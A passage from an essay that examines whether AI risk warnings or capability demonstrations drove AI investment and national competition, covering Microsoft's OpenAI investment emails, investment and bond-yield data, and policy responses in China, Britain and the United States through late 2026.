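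When OpenAI's program won its one-on-one Dota 2 matches in August 2017, Nadella sent congratulations. Altman replied a few weeks later, according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, and proposed a version that would play in teams of five. It would need computing worth perhaps $300 million at list prices, and OpenAI could pay for some of it "but not that much". Altman thought the result would be the most impressive thing in the history of AI.

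Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reports that Jason Zander, who ran Azure, wrote that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue. But he calculated that it would cost about $150 million more than the existing contract. Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox division. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for the $35 million to $50 million of computing that OpenAI still wanted.

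By January 2018 Musk was telling people that OpenAI was close to AGI. Nadella told his executives this and added that OpenAI was pushing AI further than any team inside Microsoft. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) reprints a passage in which he also admitted that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had seen no sign of such a breakthrough when he visited OpenAI a year earlier.

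One of the best-known entrepreneurs in the world promised Microsoft's executives AGI, but this did not persuade them to pay. They worried much more about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott imagined OpenAI's staff leaving "in a huff" and criticising Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that they would then produce "some big new innovation that is shared with our competition". Microsoft still declined, and OpenAI bought the computing for Dota 2 from Google.

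In this correspondence, concern about AI's dangers appears as a reason for caution about OpenAI. Microsoft's publicity staff had taken earlier guidance from Nadella to mean that the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Eric Horvitz, who later became Microsoft's chief scientific officer, preferred projects that extended human intellect. After a call with Brockman, he suspected that the Dota work came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans" and was part of Musk's effort to make people worry about AI.

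If Horvitz was right, the Dota match was a warning as well as a capability demonstration, and it put this investor off. But Horvitz was guessing from one friendly conversation. Shum's guess was that Altman wanted to beat human champions because DeepMind had done so. Brockman gave a more ordinary reason in *OpenAI Five intro*, his speech presenting the five-player version. He said the game was a good training ground because it combined teamwork, quick decisions and incomplete information. He mentioned making future systems safe only in one clause about OpenAI's mission.

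### "Very, very worried"

Seventeen months later Scott had changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, and the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became an exhibit in the Google case. The visible part opens with the ambition of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other main AI group. Scott wrote that it had been a mistake to dismiss them while they were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

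Scott's main example was BERT, a language model that Google had published the previous autumn. Microsoft had the design but still needed about six months to train its own 340-million-parameter copy, because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so by Scott's count it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. He saw the results in Google Search, which had just gained ten percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail's auto-complete, which was "getting scarily good". He wrote that he "got very, very worried" as he looked into the gaps between the two companies, and he put Microsoft several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

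Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying that it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month.

Scott changed his mind because of a competitor's language model and the discovery that his own engineers struggled to reproduce it. He had dismissed game-playing stunts, and because he was writing about all three laboratories, these very probably included Dota 2, the demonstration on which Altman had based his request. Some press accounts obscure this. *Email Microsoft didn't want seen reveals rushed decision to invest in OpenAI* attributes the stunts to Google alone, and Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, suggests that Scott meant DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

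The readable part of the email contains no argument about catastrophe, but Microsoft blacked out most of the four pages. Judge Amit Mehta allowed the company to hide sensitive statements about business strategy, including nearly everything Scott wrote about OpenAI. The public can therefore see why Scott feared Google but can only infer why he thought OpenAI was the remedy. A paragraph about human extinction would have been hard to justify hiding as business strategy, so the hidden pages more likely compare the cost of backing OpenAI with the cost of building the same thing inside Microsoft.

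In the Musk case, Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own" instead of placing such a large bet on OpenAI. Gates had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* four years before this discussion, so the participant with the best-documented exposure to the risk arguments opposed the investment. Nadella said that he and Scott went ahead because OpenAI's work on large language models looked more promising than the alternatives.

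Hood was thinking about revenue, and expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling Azure. She doubted that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic", since it was larger than 90% of public companies. The deal gave Microsoft exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing, a licence to its technology, and 85% of the outside capital, which was enough to veto any major change. When the companies announced the deal, Altman called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history, but in the emails made public so far, Microsoft's executives discuss Google, Amazon, Azure and control.

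Microsoft's refusal in 2018 and its investment in 2019 are good evidence for the rival account, though more than one thing changed between them. OpenAI had the same mission and much the same leaders in both years, and Microsoft had mostly the same executives. Google's progress in language was new, but OpenAI had also created a company in which Microsoft could own a stake. It now offered exclusive rights too, which partly addressed Scott's complaint that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

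### The ten billion and ChatGPT

Altman adjusted his case for funding to his audience. In October 2020 he texted Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars. In February 2021, while negotiating with Microsoft, he said he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more.

In April 2022 he sent Nadella and Scott a document on how OpenAI expected to reach AGI. In his covering note, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft*, he said that OpenAI had learned to use computing power to generate new data and so run "a self-improvement cycle". This was a promise about the future, made directly to the most important investor. Nadella told his colleagues that he had not fully digested it. His own notes were about ownership. "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be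 Microsoft," he wrote, thinking of the 1980s, when IBM let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella offered to pay for OpenAI's hardware and engineers in exchange for full rights to the technology.

By July 2022 he was exasperated. He wrote that Microsoft's AI business was going to lose $4 billion the following year, and that he had seen nothing like it in his 30 years in the industry. He still wanted to spend the money, but said that spending that much without control over the technology made "no sense".

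Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the next investment that summer, before ChatGPT existed as a product. ChatGPT therefore did not start the talks, although the $10 billion deal closed in January 2023, two months after its release. Microsoft did want evidence that OpenAI could make money. Altman told his staff in 2022 that OpenAI had to reach $100 million of revenue to justify the new investment, according to testimony by Mira Murati, then one of his senior managers.

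ChatGPT settled the matter by reaching 100 million users within two months. Nadella texted Altman in January to ask when OpenAI would start charging, and two weeks later to ask how many subscribers it had. Altman answered that OpenAI had 6 million daily users, which was all its computers could handle, and had turned away 50 million people. GeekWire reports from the trial that a memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion it had invested in total. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero, which seems fair given what he could have known in 2019.

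### Yearly investment beside warnings and results

The most widely used figures for AI investment across all investors come from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. In the table below, private investment means funding such as venture capital for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The corporate total adds mergers, minority stakes and share offerings.

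| Year | Private ($bn) | Corporate total ($bn) | Demonstrations | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | – | Toronto's image-recognition network | – |
| 2013 | – | 14.6 | DeepMind's Atari program | – |
| 2014 | – | 19.0 | – | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | – | 25.4 | – | Puerto Rico open letter; Altman's posts |
| 2016 | – | 33.8 | DeepMind's Go program | – |
| 2017 | 25.7 | 53.7 | OpenAI's Dota 2 program | Musk's appeal to US governors |
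| 2018 | 43.1 | 79.6 | Google's BERT | – |
| 2019 | 58.2 | 103.3 | GPT-2 | – |
| 2020 | 73.8 | 221.9 | GPT-3 | – |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 | – | – |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 | ChatGPT (30 November) | Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 | GPT-4 | Pause letter; statement on extinction |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 | – | – |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 | DeepSeek's chatbot tops Apple's download chart | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

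*Superintelligence* had no visible effect on these totals. Corporate investment grew by 31% in 2014, before investors could have absorbed the book, and by 34% in 2015 and 33% in 2016. The fastest growth before ChatGPT came in 2020, when the total more than doubled. Private investment nearly doubled in 2021.

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, private investment in AI fell by 8% and total corporate investment by 21%. This is awkward for the view that capability demonstrations drive investment, since ChatGPT was the most famous demonstration in the history of AI. The decline is also a problem for the view that warnings attract investment quickly, because the pause letter came out that March and a one-sentence statement in May put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

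The wider economy most likely hid both effects. Venture capitalists had spent heavily in 2021, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back as interest rates rose. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) presents a similar series from another source. It cautions that interest rates and market sentiment can move the figures regardless of developments in AI, and that a single large acquisition can distort a year's total.

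ChatGPT's effect is much easier to see in investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) put private investment in it at $33.9 billion in 2024, and the 2026 edition puts it at $170.9 billion in 2025, nearly half of all private AI investment. The 2026 edition describes the rise only as more than 200%, but the two figures imply about 400%, so Stanford may have revised the 2024 figure. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, so investors could consider sales as well as a famous product.

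Investment was also concentrated in a few large deals. In 2025, 28 funding deals were worth more than $1 billion each, up from 15 the year before, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone equalled about 12% of all private AI investment. A few dozen decisions therefore account for most of the recent growth, and yearly totals don't show why those investors invested.

These series also leave out what the largest technology companies invest in themselves. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, more than that year's private AI investment worldwide, with forecasts of roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and use the spending to estimate how large a productivity boom the firms must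 expect. Their method treats the spending as a bet on future profits, as the rival account would predict. Such a bet requires only the belief that AI will be enormously productive, which enthusiasts and doomsayers share.

Comparing dates in the table cannot test the founding claim, because the amounts are too small to be visible in the annual investment totals. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI about $10 million in 2017, or 0.04% of that year's private AI investment. Anthropic's first round in 2021 was less than 0.1% of that year's total. If this money changed the course of the field, it did so through what the laboratories later built, and the table would show those effects years afterwards, under demonstrations.

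### Bond yields around model releases

Economists can examine timing more closely with an event study, which compares prices just before and just after a dated piece of news. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this with US government bonds. They chose bonds because AI could affect the prices even of assets unrelated to AI companies, if investors think it will transform or end the economy.

A textbook relation explains why. The interest rate that persuades people to lend rather than spend is roughly

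r ≈ ρ + γg + p

where ρ is impatience, g the expected growth of consumption, γ how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and p the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If people come to expect growth of 5%, it rises to 6%, because they have less reason to save for a future in which they will be rich anyway. A 3% yearly chance of extinction also raises it to 6%, because they may not be around to spend their savings. Someone who believed either Altman's promises or Yudkowsky's warnings should therefore demand a higher return on a long-term bond.

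*What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, October 2025) reported that yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds typically fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) around each AI release in 2023 and 2024. In a summary of the research, MIT Sloan mistakenly wrote that bond prices fell, but prices rise when yields fall.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) now covers 30 releases, up from 15, by four laboratories from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. Long-term yields still fall and stay lower for weeks, including on inflation-protected bonds. The falls are concentrated around releases that were good news about the speed of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi interpret lower yields as a sign that investors expected slower consumption growth,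 thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity less likely, or both.

Falling fear of extinction is unlikely to explain the whole fall in yields. The estimates imply that the 2023 and 2024 releases together left yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. If fear explained all of that, then under the simple formula investors must previously have put the danger at 1.5% a year or more. Over the life of a thirty-year bond, that adds up to at least a 36% chance of catastrophe, which few bond traders can have believed in early 2023.

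The other explanation, that investors expected less growth after seeing better AI, is also strange. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, treats the pattern as a puzzle and questions that explanation. Long-term yields also depend on what investors think of the government's debt, and faster growth might have a large effect on that debt.

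The result may also depend on which releases the researchers count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI (2025)* replicates the fall in yields for models whose weights companies keep private, but finds that yields rise by about ten basis points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With both kinds in the sample, the cumulative effect is much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Perhaps investors expect different things from the two kinds of model, or perhaps a few dozen dates in a volatile market are too few to establish a pattern.

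Nobody seems to have run the same test on warnings. The pause letter and the extinction statement have exact dates, and in the simple formula an alarming statement that investors believed should push yields up. But warnings and releases come too close together to separate their effects easily. The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4, and was partly a response to it. If a release affects yields for weeks, a measurement from late March would combine any effect of the letter with the effect of GPT-4.

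An event study can also detect only surprises. If investors gradually came to believe in AGI over ten years of books, conferences and conversations, their belief would already be in the price on the day any particular product came out. The belief claim is about this kind of slow persuasion. Bond traders in 2024 are a poor stand-in for the people who funded DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015. Neither had publicly traded shares when it raised its early money, and the decisions involved a handful of people whose reasons market prices didn't reflect.

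### Where the demonstrations came from

Several of the demonstrations came from laboratories that arguments about AI risk had helped to create, so the two are not fully separate explanations for investment. DeepMind found its first investors through the Singularity Summit. OpenAI, which built the Dota 2 program, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, would very likely not have existed in its original form without Musk's fear of Google. Amodei's team built GPT-3 partly because it wanted careful people to reach the most capable models first.

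The movement played no part in other demonstrations. A university group produced the image-recognition result of 2012, and Google's researchers produced the transformer and BERT. BERT and the Gmail feature frightened Scott, so without OpenAI he would have been just as worried about Google in June 2019. But Microsoft would have had no independent laboratory with a leading language team to invest in. It would probably have done what Gates wanted and built its own, starting several years behind.

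Nadella told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when nobody else was willing to. He was defending Microsoft and had a reason to emphasise the risk it took. Amazon had subsidised OpenAI's computing before Microsoft did, although selling computing at a discount is a much smaller commitment than investing $1 billion. Microsoft invested its first billion because it feared a commercial rival, more than three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no significant product. People who feared AI were therefore not the only ones willing to wait for a return, though they were willing to do so earlier, when there was less evidence of what AI could do.

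In some cases, arguments seem to explain the early, patient investment and demonstrations the later scale. DeepMind's seed round and the billions that followed ChatGPT fit this pattern. OpenAI's first years fit it less well, because cloud companies competing for a prominent customer paid for much of the computing. Anthropic's investors in 2021 had already seen GPT-3, so even its early money followed a demonstration. But Safe Superintelligence raised billions in 2024 and 2025 without demonstrating anything, on the strength of its founder's record and a very distant goal.

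Credit for the investment can't be divided into shares between risk advocacy and capability demonstrations. Suppose Microsoft would not have invested its $13 billion unless OpenAI existed and its language models worked. Then the whole investment depended on both. But if OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by two years, the risk arguments behind its founding moved a large amount of spending forward by about two years, even though nobody who approved that spending was thinking about extinction.

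## Governments: from warnings to national competition

Microsoft put its first billion dollars into OpenAI because it feared a rival, and governments have rivals too. An official who hears that AI may soon be immensely powerful and dangerous can restrict it, try to get it before another country does, or do both. Critics who think the warnings backfired believe that officials mostly chose to compete. To show that the warnings backfired, these critics need evidence that a government heard the warnings before it acted and would have competed less without them.

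### AlphaGo and China's plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national plan for AI on 20 July 2017. The plan, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee describes in *AI Superpowers*, called for more funding and national coordination, set benchmarks for 2020 and 2025, and aimed to make China the centre of global AI innovation by 2030.

The plan is usually explained as a response to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which beat the South Korean master Lee Se-dol in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in May 2017. According to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that these defeats played a role. An article on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, goes further, calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States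 into a burst of research spending. Both accounts depend on the same two professors, whom the New York Times did not name.

The match against Ke Jie came too late to explain much of the plan. He lost his last game on 27 May, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) dates the plan's completion to 8 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a document that covers almost every field, from voice recognition to Arctic robots. The Times had reported that spring, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, that China was preparing a new multibillion-dollar programme after spending billions on earlier ones. Lee Se-dol's defeat, more than a year before the plan, is a more plausible influence. Kai-Fu Lee writes that Chinese venture investors answered the government's call by supplying 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. But the call came in the second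 half of that year, so many of those investments probably preceded it.

The State Council gave economic reasons for its AI plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Triolo and Webster quote its hope that AI would become "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading within a decade, and they advise readers to ask whose interests such an agenda serves. The plan's passages on risk concern jobs, privacy, law and social stability, and the State Council wanted AI to stay "safe, reliable and controllable". This evidence does not connect the plan to Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

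The movement may still have contributed indirectly. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, found its first large investor through the Singularity Summit, although Google was paying for the work by 2016. Beijing's plan also had influence in California, where Musk cited it as a reason for OpenAI to change course.

### Britain in 2023

In Britain the warnings reached the prime minister. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the government's statement on the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. In a speech on 26 October he read out the one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed in May, but said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

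A week later, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to test such models. The warning's political influence was unusually direct, since Sunak quoted it and then acted on it.

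The dates don't support the conclusion that fear of AI also led Britain to compete, even though the government was buying computers in the same months.

| Date in 2023 | Decision | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Budget funds a very large supercomputer and computing for AI researchers | About £900 million |
| 24 April | Taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) | £100 million |
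| 24 May | Sunak meets the three laboratory heads | None |
| 1 November | Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, during the summit | £225 million |
| 2 November | AI Safety Institute launched | Continues the taskforce's funding |

Britain evidently did not need the warnings to want more computing power. Ministers announced the largest sum a week before the open letter calling for a pause and more than two months before Sunak's meeting. They were responding to an independent review led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google executive and Cambridge professor, which found that Britain had fallen from third to tenth in the world's supercomputer rankings since 2005. However, the Bristol machine was announced around the time of the summit, and ministers presented it partly as a tool for safety research. The government elected in 2024 cancelled £1.3 billion of promised spending on computing, including the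 very large supercomputer, which it later revived. It kept the safety institute throughout, so support for the institute evidently did not depend on the computers.

The warnings changed the taskforce, which began as a competitive project. When ministers announced it in April, they wanted "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain could build and control itself. In June they appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, an investor whose notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* show that he read it early. That April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* asking companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce turned to safety research and became the institute.

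Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and many other AI companies, and agreed to sell holdings that conflicted with the job. In his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan objects that the taskforce included people with documented links to effective altruism, who helped turn government attention towards extreme, hypothetical risks. He seems to be right about the facts. But he is complaining that the movement got the kind of oversight it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it got only a race.

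### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner combined the two responses most openly. He had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund and then on OpenAI's superalignment team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages.

He estimated that more computing and better algorithms together multiplied the effective computing behind OpenAI's models by between 30,000 and a million from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. In that time, by his account, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. He expected a further gain of about 100,000 times over the next four years and a similar jump in ability, and he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that companies could then run huge numbers of copies as AI researchers and make a decade of progress in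 about a year.

Aschenbrenner thought nobody yet knew how to control the systems that would result, although he expected researchers could work it out. He also thought security at the American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their models. He concluded from these dangers that the United States had to stay ahead. A two-year lead would give it time to work on safety that a two-month lead would not, much as a leading team in the formal race model can be more cautious. He wanted the government to run its own AGI project and predicted that it would by 2027 or 2028.

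Aschenbrenner applied to countries the reasoning Altman had used about Google in 2015. It has the same weakness, because an American sprint gives China a reason to sprint, and the safety margin disappears if both do. Aschenbrenner answered that the United States should build an overwhelming lead and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint. He gave little reason to think China would hold back while the United States built that lead.

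This essay's influence on policy is harder to show than its reputation suggests. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, recommended it publicly in September 2024. Many people in Washington and the AI laboratories discussed it, but no official has published a document that names it as the reason for a decision.

Situational Awareness, in which Aschenbrenner warned of AI's dangers, did lead investors to buy AI-related shares. He founded an investment fund of the same name, with backing from Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe and from Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. Its research director was Carl Shulman, who had co-written the 2013 paper on the dangers of AI races. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to press reports, and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year by betting on businesses such as chipmakers and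 power suppliers. However, $1.5 billion is about 0.4% of what the five largest American technology firms spent on capital projects in 2025.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, put AI at the top of its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to and acquiring AGI, which it defined as a system at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. It also suggested multiyear government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for their supplies.

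The proposal came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and closely resembled it, but the timing and resemblance are the only evidence of a link. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was not unusual, and Altman had used it in his first email to Musk in 2015. The commission justified the programme by rivalry with China, and its recommendation did not mention the other half of Aschenbrenner's argument, the risk of losing control of the resulting AI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries which exploit a new technology first can shift the balance of power. This is an old strategic argument that does not depend on a fear of extinction.

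The journalist Garrison Lovely found almost no evidence in the commission's report that China was racing for AGI. Congress did not create the programme in the following year. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in his order, but its purpose was to speed up science with the government's data and computers. The commission has continued to press Congress on AI. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the commission's latest annual report, published on 18 November 2026, contains 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, and that AI, chips and data security are among its main subjects.

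### The vice-president and "AI 2027"

Better evidence exists about *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues. In it, an American company automates its research, China steals the company's best model, and officials in Washington are afraid to slow down. In one ending, the Americans carry on and the AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. In the other, they pause, regain control and later make an agreement with China.

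In May 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027" and worried about the risks it described. Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He hoped the pope might provide moral leadership.

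Vice President Vance read the warning in *AI 2027* and took it at least somewhat seriously, but he responded with the race argument. He did not get that argument from Kokotajlo, whose scenario presents the race as the path to disaster. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The scenario seems to have added a worry to his existing view without changing the administration's policy. In July 2025 the administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*.

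### Washington and Beijing in 2026

By September 2026 the warnings were coming from the heads of AI companies. On the 12th Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk agreed. Trump replied the next day that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed unidentified "negative forces" for bringing up things that would not happen, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), a reprinted news report.

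On 26 September, after a three-day summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, quotes him likening fears about AI to other alarms he regards as hoaxes and saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Trump wants to win because he accepts that AI is immensely powerful and believes the gains would be large. Fear of extinction can't be his motive, because he dismisses the idea that AI might kill everyone.

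Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside assessors, and report the findings to an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the one-page document has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, doubts that the commitments go much beyond what the companies had already promised. It says the most important part may be an agreement to meet regularly on safety standards. Amodei had said that competitors could not coordinate a slower pace without an antitrust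 waiver, and four of the companies already face a lawsuit for agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the new term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Under the order, the term applies even to government chatbots. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition, which puts the deadline at 28 November.

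Oversight has grown since then, mostly in response to break-ins by AI systems. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. It first met at the end of October to consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies. One of its vice chairs, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, is also investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts connects the tougher enforcement to the recent breaches, above all the July attack on Hugging Face. Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he shares the critics' suspicion of their warnings.

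The Justice Department's new task force is more clearly about rivalry. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force's founding memorandum, dated 13 October, starts from the president's instruction that America should lead the world in AI. The task force is to protect that lead from foreign states and criminals and to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

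The talks with China have gone further than Trump's remarks in September suggested. The two governments resumed official AI talks in May for the first time since 2024. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at the Washington summit they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. On 29 September Trump was still saying that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports his warning against illusions about their differences.

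Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control but military decisions are not mentioned. The agreement Bessent described looks like a broader version of the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, that people should control any use of nuclear weapons. Neither included a way to verify compliance.

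Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured guardrails "at least on a minimum basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, citing Reuters. In a speech to leaders at the APEC summit on the same trip, he opposed any "globalist" regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he told Fox News the two countries would work together on reasonable rules.

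The competition over chips continued regardless. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries that now need licences.

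### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who helped build the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has warned about race talk. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, distinguishes the danger of a race from the danger of talking about one. Leaders who believe they are in a race may neglect safety and refuse to cooperate, even if their supposed rival isn't racing. His *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that the evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak, and that Americans who act as if it is might bring such a race about. China's 2017 AI plan partly supports him, since its targets concern industry and innovation rather than AGI.

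Talk of a race with China is also useful to companies. In May 2023, when Altman was talking about the dangers of AI, he told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, and by then OpenAI was asking the White House for lighter rules so that America could stay ahead of China. This suggests that in Washington the race argument replaced the warnings at least as much as it grew out of them.

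The AI Now Institute argues that AGI talk gives the technology "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build it another will. This gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of present systems. The institute thinks extinction warnings have much the same effect. They make flawed products look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must keep dangerous tools away from China. Officials then turn that idea into export controls. O'Sullivan adds that a supposed contest for permanent dominance makes racing look "patriotic rather than reckless".

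The export controls are the best test of this argument, and the result is mixed. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, officials cited military modernisation and human rights abuses, not the risk of extinction. But the movement had paid for some of the expertise. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a Georgetown University centre on security and technology. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and left a few months before the rule came out. Colleagues from the centre who had written about chip controls also went into government. Matheny's career is good evidence that the movement had access to policymakers, and it makes influence plausible, but American officials had already been restricting technology sales to China for years.

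The history AI Now recounts is evidence against putting too much blame on AI risk advocates. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed. The program was driven by military hopes and by fear that Japan would dominate AI. Competition with Japan was clearly enough reason for officials to spend without any warnings from Yudkowsky, who was a small child at the time.

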